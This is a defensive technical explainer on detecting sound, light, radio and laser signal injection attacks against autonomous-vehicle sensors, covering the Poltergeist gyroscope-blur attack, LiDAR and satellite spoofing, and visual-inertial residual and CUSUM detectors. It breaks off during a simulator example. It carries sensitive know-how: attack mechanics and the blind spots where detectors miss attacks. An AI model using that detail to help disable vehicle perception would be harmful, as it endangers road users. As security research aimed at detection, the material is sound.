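# Detecting sensor signal injection attacks on autonomous vehicles: what detectors catch and what they miss

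## What is a signal injection attack, and what traces does it leave?

In a signal injection attack, an attacker aims sound, light or radio waves at a sensor so that it reports a false measurement. The attacker needn't break into the vehicle's software or join its network, because the false value enters at the sensor and the rest of the system handles it like any other reading. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks since the mid-2010s on drones, phones, standalone cameras and a few road vehicles. Detecting an attack while it is under way is harder than it first appears, because a bad road causes many of the same effects in the data, in milder form.

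An automated vehicle carries several kinds of sensor because no single kind covers everything. Cameras capture colour and fine detail but work badly in poor light. LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional point cloud of the surroundings. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It copes with fog and rain and measures speed directly, but its resolution is coarser. Ultrasonic sensors cover the last few metres when parking, and *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors* (2026) reports a large literature on physical attacks against them. Satellite navigation gives the vehicle's position on the map. When the satellite signal drops out, an inertial measurement unit (IMU) tracks the vehicle's motion, using gyroscopes to measure rotation rate and accelerometers to measure acceleration.

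Software turns these measurements into driving in stages, which *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) groups into perception, planning and control. In perception, an object detector (a neural network that searches each camera image) returns a box around each object, a label such as "car", and a detection confidence from 0 to 1. Planning estimates the vehicle's position, predicts where other objects are heading and chooses a path. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage relies on the previous stage's output being correct, so a sensor error can affect braking.

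Encryption and digital signatures do little against signal injection. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, and a digital signature proves which device sent it and that nobody changed it on the way, but both protect a measurement only after it has become a number. If sound shakes a gyroscope, the false reading still comes from the right chip, over an intact cable, with a valid signature. *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the researchers behind one such attack, who complained of embedded systems that "blindly trust the unvalidated integrity of sensor outputs". A defender therefore has to check whether the value itself is plausible, which proof of its origin cannot show.

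### The Poltergeist case, step by step

*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) combined two weaknesses that others had mostly studied separately: sound can disturb motion sensors, and odd-looking images can fool object detectors. The camera's stabiliser connects the two.

Image stabilisation reduces motion blur by moving the lens, the image sensor or the cropped picture to cancel the camera shake that a gyroscope measures. The gyroscope is a chip containing a microscopic mass on springs. When the camera turns, the mass shifts, and the chip converts the shift into a rotation rate. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency shifts it too. The chip samples this fast vibration at much longer intervals, so the samples can trace a slow, smooth curve, much as a spoked wheel on film can seem to creep forwards. The chip's output can then look like an ordinary gentle rotation.

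The stabiliser then corrects for that rotation. Because the camera never turned, the correction is the only movement, and it blurs an image that would otherwise have been sharp.

Ji and colleagues calculated how large the smear should be. Roll is the camera's rotation about the line it points along. A false roll rate of ω radians per second during an exposure of *T* seconds turns the picture through an angle of ω*T*, so a point *r* pixels from the centre of rotation smears over ω*Tr* pixels. For illustration, a false rate of 0.5 radians per second over a fiftieth of a second turns the picture by 0.01 radians, which smears a point 500 pixels from the centre over 5 pixels. Each pixel in the picture is an average of the parts of the scene that moved across it.

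This smear has the same shape that real shake would produce in a camera with no stabiliser, so you can't tell the cause from the image alone. Driving doesn't mask the attack either. Ji and colleagues model the gyroscope's reading as the sum of the true motion, the injected motion and some noise, so an ideal stabiliser removes the true motion and leaves the injected part in the image. They concede that real stabilisers are more complicated. When they played speech, white noise and plain tones at the same volume as the attack, the sensor's output barely changed.

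Blur can mislead an object detector in three ways. A *hiding* attack makes it miss a real object, a *creating* attack makes it report an object that is not there, and an *altering* attack makes it mislabel a real object. In early trials with an image editor's blur filters, a car that scored 0.997 for detection confidence in the sharp picture scored 0.919 under slight blur and was not detected under medium blur. Blur also made the detector report a "person" in an empty patch of scene with a score of 0.902, and label a car that had scored 0.979 as a "bus" with a score of 0.99. Confidence can therefore fall before an object is hidden, but a created or altered object may score as high as a correct detection.

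Most of the study was done in simulation. The team applied computed blur to 200 images from each of two public driving datasets and ran five object detectors on them, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving software. The attack hid objects every time. It made detectors report a nonexistent object that would matter on the road in 87.9% of attempts overall. When that object had to be of a chosen class, average success dropped to between 17% and 46%, depending on the detector and the dataset.

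For the road test, the team mounted a Samsung phone in a car as a substitute for the car's own camera and placed the sound source in the cabin with it. They drove around a city at 20–30 km/h and recorded twelve five-second videos, one for each kind of attack in each of four places. They then ran the resulting 1,800 images through a single detector, Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded, with the attack's target in brackets.

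| Place | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | 98.1% (person) | 17.1% (truck) | 81.4% (car to bus) |
| City crossroad | 100% (car) | 75.7% (bus) | 54.4% (car to boat) |
| Tunnel | 100% (car) | 43.9% (truck) | 15.0% (traffic light to person) |
| Campus road | 95.2% (car) | 37.9% (person) | 21.7% (car to person) |

These figures are easy to overinterpret. Each cell is one clip of 150 consecutive, nearly identical images, which carry much less information than 150 separate trials. The targets also differ from place to place, so the gap between 17% and 76% for creating may reflect the choice of truck or bus as much as the street.

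The gap between hiding objects and creating or altering them does seem solid, and it matters because a vehicle does not act on single images. Its tracking software follows objects from frame to frame and tolerates an occasional missed detection. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, uses a rule of thumb that an attack must succeed in at least 90% of frames to count as reliably continuous. Hiding met that threshold in all four places, while creating and altering met it in none. Ji and colleagues did not measure how a car would have responded; the evidence of driving failures under this attack comes from simulators.

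### Has anyone tested a production car?

Ji and colleagues did not attack a camera built into a car, and they wrote that it was "not clear what products today are at risk". Five years later, that has hardly changed. The journal version of their attack, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023), adds two lane detectors to the five object detectors, but its abstract mentions no production vehicle. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), a study of drones whose camera hangs on a gimbal (a motorised mount that turns the camera to keep its view steady), lists the platforms used to test earlier acoustic attacks: drone controllers, smartphones, a toy car and a drone gimbal.

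The other recent experiment, *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026), attacked a webcam with no stabiliser by shaking its parts directly with sound. At the most harmful pitches, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by a little over 7%. The attack caused all three kinds of error: missed objects, invented objects and wrong labels. So sound can do some harm even to a camera without a stabiliser. But the effect was small compared with Poltergeist's, and this was a bench test, with the webcam fixed to the loudspeaker and filming pictures on a monitor.

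In 2016 researchers attacked the ultrasonic sensors, radar and cameras of a production car, the Tesla Model S. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested LiDAR attacks on a moving vehicle, but it was a research platform running open-source driving software on a private road.

None of this work up to mid-2026 tests sound against the stabilised camera of a production car, though it would not include a carmaker's private tests. The risk to a given car also depends on whether its camera has a gyroscope-driven stabiliser. Zhang and colleagues are sceptical of acoustic attacks on deployed vehicles generally, because the source has to be close and well aligned, and the sensor's mounting and shielding can spoil the effect. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, weakens the effect further.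 But this defence has also had little testing, since only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues tabulated had faced a system with sensor fusion.

### Where to look for traces

The most general trace is disagreement between sensors. A gyroscope under attack indicates a turn when the wheel, steering and camera data show none. On the demonstration platform *HEMA* (2025), sound corrupts the IMU of a small vehicle, and the wheel-speed readings stop matching the IMU's. The vehicle still jerks about unless a countermeasure acts on the mismatch. To remove this trace, an attacker would have to falsify a second sensor in step with the first. The trace is difficult for a defender to use because healthy sensors also disagree a little all the time.

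Changes in the object detector's output are easier to monitor, since every detector already produces a confidence score. A car directly ahead that scores 0.99 for two seconds and then vanishes is suspicious. A lorry that appears from nowhere is also suspicious, though its score alone may not reveal the attack. Confidence scores also fall suddenly in real traffic when one vehicle passes behind another.

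Motion blur in the image is weak evidence of an attack, because potholes and long exposures at night also cause it. Coloured stripes, which electromagnetic attacks can produce, are much stronger evidence.

An attack can also leave electrical traces in the sensor's own signal. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son and colleagues (2015) played sound at 15 models of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. The standard deviation of those seven models' output, a measure of how much it varies, rose to dozens of times its normal value, which even a simple detector could spot. One of the two drones they attacked crashed in all 20 trials.

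Later attackers aimed for smoother false readings, either pushing the sensor's reading in a chosen direction or setting its value. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), this control often lasted only one or two seconds, and at best about 30, because the sensor's sampling rate drifts and the attacker's signal falls out of sync with it. Some chips respond to sound along only one axis. Even when an attack leaves no noise, it may therefore leave an unexplained drift in the reading or a disturbance on a single axis.

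Finally, a false reading may describe motion that the vehicle could not have made. Tyres on a dry road hold a car against a sideways acceleration of roughly one *g*, which limits a car at 30 km/h to turning at about 67 degrees per second. A gyroscope that reports 200 degrees per second at that speed is wrong, whatever the cause. A false reading of 30 would pass the same check, so physical limits catch only crude attacks. Tighter checks must compare the reading with what the driver or the software commanded.

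Which of these traces appear depends on the energy used and where it enters. Electromagnetic injection can target the cable between a camera's image sensor and its processor. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) did this to eight off-the-shelf cameras, none of them in a production car, and sorted the results into the same categories of hiding, creating and altering. It examined the damage in detail on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The hardware discarded corrupted lines of the picture, set an error flag and wrote the next good line into the gap. Because neighbouring lines record different colours, everything below the gap came out in the wrong colours, as horizontal stripes. Larger losses stitched parts of successive frames together. Besides the stripes, the attack left a log full of transmission errors and a raw video file of 380,928 bytes instead of 384,000. The IMU can't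 help detect this attack, because no sensor has reported any motion to check against it.

Lasers aimed at a camera distort the image and also do not affect the motion sensors. A pulsed laser can create sound at a gyroscope, though Zhang and colleagues note that this has so far been done only in the laboratory. A defender would look for the same traces as in any other acoustic attack.

LiDAR spoofing adds false laser returns or overwrites real ones. The forged points may not fit the geometry of the scene, such as when an object appears behind something that should block it, or they may flicker between scans. Newer units vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, so many forged returns don't match. A camera pointed the same way offers a further check.

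An attack on satellite navigation may cause no sudden change. A careful attacker first matches the genuine signals, gradually overpowers them and only then moves the reported position. This leaves a slow drift between that position and the one estimated from the IMU, wheels or LiDAR. A detector built to compare camera motion with an IMU would miss both this attack and forged LiDAR points.

### Residuals, thresholds and error rates

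Detectors measure a trace as a number. When the trace is a disagreement between sensors, the number is the residual, which is the difference between a measurement and the value predicted from another source. Suppose a gyroscope reports a turn of 0.50 radians per second, while the movement of the scene in an unaffected camera implies 0.02. The residual is then 0.48. Even in normal driving the residual is rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and their clocks are not perfectly synchronized. The designer therefore picks a threshold, the value above which a residual or score raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.10, the residual in this example would raise an alarm.

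Testers then count how often the detector is right. Here are invented counts for 100 video clips with an attack and 1,000 without.

| | Attacked clips | Attack-free clips |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 20 |
| No alarm | 10 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of attack-free cases that raise an alarm, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that raises an alarm on every clip has a true-positive rate of 100% but is useless. Raising the threshold lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged, so a designer who wants fewer false alarms usually has to accept more missed attacks. The unit of counting also matters, because a false-positive rate of 2% per five-second clip means far more false alarms than 2% per journey.

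## How does comparing inertial readings with visual motion expose an attack?

A camera and a gyroscope on the same rigid mount turn together, so if the rotation rates they measure differ by a large amount, at least one of them is wrong. To calculate this difference, called the residual, a detector aligns the sensors' clocks and axes, uses the gyroscope reading to predict how the image should move, measures how it actually moved, and subtracts one from the other. It then tests whether the residual is too large, or has lasted too long, to be noise. Engineers have used most of these steps for years to stabilize phone video and build maps, so there is good evidence of where they fail.

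### Synchronising and calibrating the sensors

The detector first needs to know the time offset between the two sensors' clocks. Cuttini, Di Tommaso and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Scale for Insta360 Structure-from-Motion from the Camera's Embedded IMU*, measured this for a handheld 360-degree camera. They estimated the camera's rotation from the video alone, then shifted the gyroscope's record in one-millisecond steps to find the best match. The best match had a correlation of 0.993 at an offset of 2 milliseconds, though the method could only determine the offset to within about 5 milliseconds. They also tried every way of pairing the gyroscope's axes with the camera's, since the two sets of axes may be labelled differently.

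If the assumed time between frames is slightly off, the video and gyroscope records drift apart even when they match well at the start. An error of 0.1% puts them 0.6 seconds apart after ten minutes. With the wrong interval, Cuttini and colleagues found that video and gyroscope disagreed by 3 to 4 degrees from one frame to the next during brisk walking. With the right interval, the disagreement was 0.05 to 0.18 degrees. Their frames were roughly a fifth of a second apart, so the timing error alone looked like a rotation of 15 to 20 degrees per second. An injected rotation of 0.5 radians per second (29 degrees per second) is not much larger. To catch timing errors, they estimate the time offset again for the first and last quarters of the recording and reject the result if the two estimates differ by more than 60 milliseconds.

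The detector also needs the angle between the sensors, because a gyroscope mounted slightly askew registers part of a left turn as roll. Cuttini and colleagues estimate this angle from ordinary footage by finding the fixed rotation that best maps the gyroscope's turns onto the camera's. *Unleashing the Power of Discrete-Time State Representation* (2025) instead uses printed markers, and adjusts the sensors' relative position, angle and timing until the predicted marker corners line up with the observed ones. The motion tracker *sqrtVINS* (2025) keeps adjusting these values as it runs, because any error in the time offset causes an error in the estimated position and orientation. Continuous adjustment suits a vehicle because heat and vibration shift the sensor mounts, but in a detector it could also treat a slow false rotation as a calibration error and correct for it.

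### Turning a rotation rate into pixels

In the simplest model of a camera, a point at an angle θ from the lens's axis lands *f* tan θ pixels from the centre of the picture, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. For small angles tan θ is almost equal to θ, so turning the camera through a small angle moves a point near the centre by *f* times that angle. A rotation rate ω that lasts for one frame interval *t* turns the camera through ω*t*. Therefore:

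pixel shift ≈ *f* × ω × *t*

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, rotates at 0.5 radians per second and records 30 frames per second, the image shifts by 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 30, or about 17 pixels per frame. To test navigation software, *LBDU-VIO* (2026) shifted recorded images by 10 pixels, at a focal length of 458.654 pixels, and gave the equivalent rotation as about 1.25 degrees. The formula gives the same angle, since 10 ÷ 458.654 is 0.0218 radians, or 1.25 degrees.

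The formula is less accurate towards the edges of the image. At 500 pixels from the centre, the shift in this example is about 21 pixels instead of 17. The formula also covers only turns to the side and up or down, not roll, which rotates the image around its centre.

To handle rotation about all three axes, the detector combines the gyroscope readings taken between two frames into a rotation matrix **R** and multiplies each pixel's position by **KRK**⁻¹, where **K** is a matrix holding the focal length and the image centre. Li, Liu and Wang (2021) used this method on phones in *DeepOIS* to predict where every pixel should move. The prediction does not depend on how far away anything is. *Enhancing Feature Tracking With Gyro Regularization* (2015) notes that distance affects only the movement caused by the camera changing position, and treats that movement as negligible.

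A car's change of position between frames isn't negligible. At 50 km/h the car covers 46 centimetres between frames, and a signpost 20 metres ahead that appears 200 pixels from the centre of the image moves outwards by nearly 5 pixels. Driving forwards spreads points in the image away from the direction of travel, while turning sweeps them all the same way, so the two can be told apart. Distant points also help, because they shift fully with the car's rotation but barely with its change of position.

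This shift is easy to confuse with motion blur, which follows the same formula with the exposure time in place of the frame interval. If each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the same rotation smears a point over 5 pixels within one frame and moves it 17 pixels by the next. A smear looks the same whether the point moved left or right, but the shift between frames has a direction that the detector can compare with the sign of the gyroscope reading.

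### Measuring the motion and forming the residual

Optical flow is the apparent movement of image points from one frame to the next. To measure it, Cuttini and colleagues picked out corners in the image, tracked them into the next frame, then tracked them back and discarded any that did not return to where they started. They fitted a rotation to small random samples of the remaining points and kept the rotation that fit most points. This step matters on a road because some points are on other vehicles. Visual odometry estimates the camera's change of position as well as its rotation.

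The residual can be a difference between two rotation rates or a distance in pixels. Xu, Deng and Zhang use a pixel distance in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*. They build a small three-dimensional map from recent frames, use the vehicle's current motion estimate to predict where each map point will appear next, and average the distances between the predicted and observed points. They set the threshold for this average by experiment.

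A large residual does not show which sensor is faulty. The patent application *Attack Detection and Countermeasures for Autonomous Navigation* (Arafin and Kornegay, 2024) describes nearly the same comparison, but uses the IMU as the reference to detect an attack on the camera instead, in which old frames are replayed. The method needs at least one reading that the attacker has not tampered with.

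### Why not compare acceleration?

Adding up a gyroscope's readings over one frame interval gives an angle, which the detector can compare with the angle from the video. The detector can then start again from zero at the next frame, so small errors don't have time to build up.

Accelerometer readings are much harder to compare with visual motion. Software has to add up the readings over time to get speed, then add up the speeds to get distance, and it needs to know the starting speed. It also has to remove gravity, which the accelerometer measures along with the vehicle's acceleration. If the estimated tilt of the sensor is wrong by one degree, about 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity remains in the reading and looks like the vehicle accelerating sideways or forward.

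Sensors also drift. Cuttini and colleagues left a camera on a table for eleven minutes, and the accelerometer's zero point moved by 0.042 metres per second squared, apparently as it warmed up. A constant error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so an uncorrected error of this size puts the estimated position off by 2.1 metres after ten seconds and by 76 metres after a minute. The gyroscope's zero point moved by 0.30 degrees per second in the same recording. Over one thirtieth of a second, that error adds up to a hundredth of a degree, or about 0.17 pixels in the running example.

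Even with a perfect accelerometer, the comparison would be difficult because video from a single camera shows the direction of travel but not the distance. A toy car rolling past model houses produces the same video as a real car passing real ones. Cuttini and colleagues use the accelerometer to recover the missing scale, but they find that this works poorly when the camera moves at constant velocity, since the accelerometer then measures little besides gravity. A car cruising on a motorway moves at constant velocity.

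Position can still be used, even though the IMU's estimate drifts away from the camera's. Arafin and Kornegay warn that comparing the two estimates directly "may result in high false-positive rates", so they train a small neural network to predict the drift over windows of about ten seconds. The residual is the gap between the predicted and actual drift. This makes the comparison usable, but the model has to be trained and may not fit another vehicle's sensors. Comparing rotation is simpler for detecting a disturbed gyroscope.

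### How the camera's mounting changes the comparison

Suppose a vehicle drives straight while sound adds a false right turn of 0.5 radians per second to its gyroscope reading. Right turns are positive, and we ignore noise and delays.

If the camera sits in a fixed mount with no stabilisation, an attack on the gyroscope doesn't change the picture. The gyroscope reads 0.5 radians per second while the video shows no turn, so the residual is 0.5 radians per second, or 17 pixels per frame. The detector needs only a calibrated camera and gyroscope.

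Image stabilisation complicates this comparison because the false gyroscope reading also moves the picture. The stabiliser compensates for a right turn that never happened, so the scene shifts as if the camera were turning left. The gyroscope reads +0.5, while the stabilised video implies −0.5. The residual appears even larger, but that doesn't necessarily make the attack easier to catch.

But if a real jolt turns the camera to the right at 0.5, the gyroscope correctly reads 0.5, while the stabiliser holds the picture still and the finished video shows no turn. Comparing the two gives a residual of 0.5 without an attack, so the detector would raise a false alarm whenever the stabiliser cancelled out a real turn. Cuttini and colleagues had to leave out older recordings because stabilisation had broken the link between the picture's orientation and the gyroscope.

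Undoing the stabiliser's correction before measuring the motion fixes this. The video then implies no turn during the attack and a turn of 0.5 during the real jolt, as it would without stabilisation. If software crops the picture, the detector needs the original frames or a record of how far the crop moved. If the lens moves, it needs the lens position. To produce steadier video, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Online Fused Video Stabilization*, logged the gyroscope and lens position of a Google Pixel 4 phone 200 times a second and subtracted the lens's movement from the optical flow. A detector would need the same subtraction.

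Phones can provide this information. The official Android Developers page *OisSample* describes a record that gives the time and the lens's shift in pixels. For instance, if the optical centre is at (1000, 500), a reported shift of (3, 0) moves it to (1003, 500). Whether a car's camera supplies similar data depends on its maker.

Li, Liu and Wang trained a neural network to predict, without knowing the lens position, how the picture will move once the stabiliser has acted. Its only input is the gyroscope. On a phone without a stabiliser, ordinary gyroscope predictions missed hand-marked points by an average of 0.688. On a similar phone with a moving lens, the error rose to 1.038, and the network reduced it to 0.709. In principle this would work for detection too, because the network learns how the picture moves when the gyroscope is right, so a false reading should make its prediction wrong.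 However, Li, Liu and Wang built it to line up photographs and did not test it against attacks.

Whichever method it uses, the detector has to read the gyroscope that drives the stabiliser. A car may well have a separate IMU for navigation, which the sound might not affect. That IMU would correctly read zero, the corrected video would also imply zero, and the detector would find nothing wrong while the stabiliser kept blurring the picture.

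A gimbal reverses the pattern. In the drone gimbals that Li and colleagues attacked in *Banshee*, the gyroscope sits in the camera housing, and motors use its readings to hold the camera steady. When sound adds a false right turn of +0.5, the motors turn the camera left at −0.5. The two cancel in the gyroscope's reading, which stays close to zero, as if the camera were still, while the camera swings left.

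The video reveals the attack because the whole scene moves while the gyroscope reads zero. Li and colleagues suggest this comparison as a defence and note that it needs no sensor beyond the drone's own camera. It also works when the gimbal is deliberately panning to follow something, since the gyroscope and the video then show the same turn.

A second IMU on the drone's body can help, but only if the detector also uses the angles of the gimbal's joints. In this example, the body's IMU reads zero because the drone is flying straight, and the camera's gyroscope reads zero because of the attack, so the two readings agree. Adding the movement of the joints to the body's rotation gives the camera's real rotation of −0.5, which contradicts its gyroscope. This check works even in the dark, when the video is no use.

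| Camera | Gyroscope reading | Turn implied by the video | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no stabilisation | +0.5 | 0 | Calibrated camera and gyroscope |
| Moving lens or moving crop | +0.5 | −0.5 | Lens position, or frames from before the crop |
| Gimbal | Near 0 | −0.5 | Video and the camera's own gyroscope, or a body IMU with joint angles |

In real devices, the lens can move only so far, so it cannot cancel a steady false turn for long. Once it reaches its limit, the picture stops sliding and the camera behaves like a fixed one. Gimbal motors respond after a delay, so part of the false rotation remains visible in the gyroscope's reading.

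### Adding up small residuals

If the normal noise has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a residual of 17 pixels is more than eight standard deviations out, and a threshold on a single frame is enough to detect it. A weak false rotation that shifts the residual by only 1 pixel per frame, or half a standard deviation, is harder to detect because any one frame looks normal.

The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total. For each new frame, it adds the residual, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, trace the method to Page's 1954 work. Factories use it to notice when a machine has gone slightly out of adjustment.

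Suppose the residuals are measured in standard deviations and the designer wants to catch a shift of 0.5. The allowance is half that shift, 0.25. Each frame, the detector adds the residual minus the allowance to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would go negative. If the first four residuals are 0.9, −0.7, 1.2 and 0.6, the total goes to 0.65, then 0, then 0.95, then 1.30. Without an attack, the residuals average zero, so the total tends to lose 0.25 per frame and keeps returning to zero. During the attack they average 0.5, so the total tends to gain 0.25 per frame.

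A quick estimate of the delay is the threshold divided by this gain. That gives 20 frames for a threshold of 5 and 80 frames for a threshold of 20. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a better approximation, which they credit to Siegmund. For an average change of *d* per frame, the average number of frames before an alarm is

(*e*^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) ÷ 2*d*²

where *b* is the threshold plus 1.166. Setting *d* to −0.25 gives the time between false alarms, and +0.25 gives the delay in detecting the attack.

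| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 142 frames (5 seconds) | 17 frames (0.6 seconds) |
| 10 | 2,070 frames (69 seconds) | 37 frames (1.2 seconds) |
| 20 | 315,600 frames (2.9 hours) | 77 frames (2.6 seconds) |

The times assume 30 frames per second and independent noise with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The delays are a little shorter than the quick estimate because the total can't fall below zero, so a chance run of low residuals at the start delays detection less. Tables from SAS, a statistics-software company, provide a check on the approximation because their values were calculated numerically. For the same average gain and loss per frame, they give 141.69 and 17.05 frames at a threshold of 5, and 2,071.51 and 36.71 at a threshold of 10. The tables stop at 10, so the last row relies on the formula alone,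 but the formula is close enough at 5 and 10 that it is unlikely to be far off at 20.

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 20 makes detection about four and a half times slower and false alarms more than two thousand times rarer. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general rule that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Testing each frame separately with a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 740 frames and takes about 160 frames to catch the weak attack. CUSUM with a threshold of 8 has the same false alarm rate and catches the attack in 29 frames.

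An attacker could inject a turn in either direction, so a detector needs one total for right turns and another for left. Using two totals halves the time between false alarms, from 2.9 hours to about 1.5 hours.

The assumption of independent noise centred on zero is a bigger worry, because gyroscope drift breaks it. The drift of 0.30 degrees per second that Cuttini and colleagues measured shifts the residual by 0.17 pixels per frame, or 0.09 standard deviations here. This shift is well inside the allowance, but it slows the total's return to zero, and the formula then gives a false alarm about every ten minutes instead of every 2.9 hours. A detector using CUSUM therefore has to keep re-estimating the gyroscope's zero point, for example whenever the car is standing still. The table shows how delay trades against false alarms, but it can't be used to predict how often an alarm would sound on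 a real road.

### When healthy sensors disagree

Most false alarms start with the camera. Blur softens the corners used for tracking, so the detector has fewer points to work with and locates them less accurately. Discarding blurred frames would be a serious mistake in a detector, because a successful attack on a stabilised camera produces them. Cuttini and colleagues use a system that discards frames that are too blurred, but they use it for mapping, where this is sensible. In a detector, a run of frames with no usable visual measurement should count as a warning, though a dark road can also cause such a run.

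Fog, darkness and blank tunnel walls leave few features to track, even when the picture is sharp. In a comparison on phones, Li, Liu and Wang found that methods that used only the picture failed on low-light and low-texture examples, where the gyroscope still worked normally. High speed has a similar effect because points stay in view for less time. Xu and colleagues attribute false alarms in simulated highway driving to a shortage of stable points, and their detector did not work at all in fog.

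Moving traffic is a subtler problem because the visual measurement can look excellent and still be wrong. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction while a bus crosses ten metres ahead at 5 metres per second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 30 frames per second, points on the bus move about 17 pixels per frame, the same shift that a rotation of 0.5 radians per second would cause. If the bus fills most of the view, its points determine the motion estimate, and the video implies a turn that the gyroscope correctly doesn't show. The attack detector can exclude vehicles using an object detector's boxes, or keep only distant points, but both leave it with less of the picture. Relying on the object detector is also risky because attacks often aim to mislead it.

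Most cameras also have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. *Challenges in Monocular Visual Odometry* (2017) lists this among the causes of significant error in visual odometry. If reading out the whole picture takes 20 milliseconds, a car turning at 0.5 radians per second turns 0.01 radians between the top row and the bottom row, which makes upright posts lean by about 10 pixels from top to bottom. A steady turn has little effect on the comparison, because each row still moves by the usual 17 pixels from one frame to the next. A changing rotation rate causes errors, because the top and bottom rows then record different parts of the motion. Li, Liu and Wang divide the picture into six horizontal bands and match each one with the gyroscope readings from its own exposure. If the lens moves, the correction also has to use the lens's position when each row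 was exposed, as Shi and colleagues do.

An error in the clock offset works in much the same way. A 20-millisecond error has no effect in a steady turn, because the gyroscope's reading was the same 20 milliseconds earlier. When a car enters a bend and its rotation rate rises by 1 radian per second each second, the same error creates a residual of 0.02 radians per second, or less than a pixel per frame. A pothole that changes the rate ten times as fast creates a residual of nearly 7 pixels per frame. Timing faults can therefore go unnoticed on a smooth road and set off alarms on a rough one, where blur already makes the visual measurement less reliable.

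## How well have visual-inertial detectors worked in tests?

Visual-inertial detectors have caught nearly every attack in a simulator and in clear weather. Nobody appears to have published a test of one against real sound in a moving car, so we still don't know how they would do on a road. Most of the evidence comes from two closely related detectors. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which compares each camera image with the view the car should have if its estimate of its own motion is right. In 2025, Xu and colleagues from the same group extended the method from cars to robots in general.

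### From map points to an alarm

Both detectors begin by finding corners in the image, small spots where the brightness changes sharply. They give each corner a 256-bit code that records the pattern of light and dark around it, so the software can recognise it in later frames. When the same corner is seen from two camera positions, the software can calculate its position in three dimensions, and the corner becomes a map point. PhyScout keeps a map point only if the software has observed it in more than two frames and found it in over a quarter of the frames where it should have been visible.

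The software pairs each map point with the corner near its predicted position that has the most similar code. It then adjusts the vehicle's estimated position and orientation to minimize the distances within the pairs. The residual is the mean error that remains.

Neither paper explores how the adjustment can cancel a false motion almost completely and leave a normal error. This can happen when the pairs are correct, because the true motion then fits them all at once. The error stays high only if the false motion put the predictions so far off that the software paired points with the wrong corners. In the 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues attribute the abnormally high error to incorrect pairs. A detector built this way should catch a violent false motion easily, but it may miss a gentle one.

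One number can't separate a false motion from a hidden pedestrian, so the 2025 detector applies four rules. These are its default thresholds:

| What the attack falsifies | Mean error | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's motion | Above 40, whole image | None |
| The vehicle's position | Below 20, whole image | Position changes by more than 20 |
| An object's presence (hiding) | Below 20, inside the object's predicted box | The object has vanished from the detector's output |
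| An object's label | Below 20, inside the object's box | The label has changed |

Three of the rules need a low error. If a false satellite signal suddenly moves the car across town on the map, the street still moves past the car normally, so a jump in position combined with a normal error suggests an attack. If the object detector loses a car ahead, the software predicts where that car's box should now be and checks the points inside it. Points that are still in the right place suggest that the car is still there. If a lorry had pulled in front, its corners would have replaced those points and the error should have risen. The label rule uses the same logic. If a car's points have carried on moving as before, the object is still a car, even if the detector now labels it a bird.

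PhyScout also has a rule for invented objects. It assigns the corners inside the new box the distance that the object detector reported. If nothing is there, the corners belong to something else, such as a distant kerb, and the software predicts their positions incorrectly.

These rules leave some cases uncovered. A jump in position with an error of 30 satisfies neither of the first two. An object that the detector missed from the start never had a box, so the hiding rule has nothing to base a prediction on. The thresholds are also less settled than they appear in the table. The stated default for objects is 20, but the 2025 plots use 10, as PhyScout did. The printed formula for the position rule has its second inequality sign reversed, though the text makes the intended rule clear.

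### What happened in the simulator

For both papers, the researchers connected CARLA, a driving simulator, to version 7.0 of the Apollo driving software. CARLA supplied the camera images and moved the car, while Apollo planned the route and speed. The detector ran alongside Apollo and received the images and the car's estimated position. In the 2025 study, Xu and colleagues ran ten simulations for each attack in each setting, varying the starting points and obstacles. The settings included sunshine, a rainy night and fog.

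In the false-motion example, the attack began at frame 100 and shifted the car's reported sideways position by another 0.2 in each of ten frames. Apollo steered to correct a drift that had never happened, and the car hit a roadside obstacle. The mean error rose to 132, above the threshold of 40.

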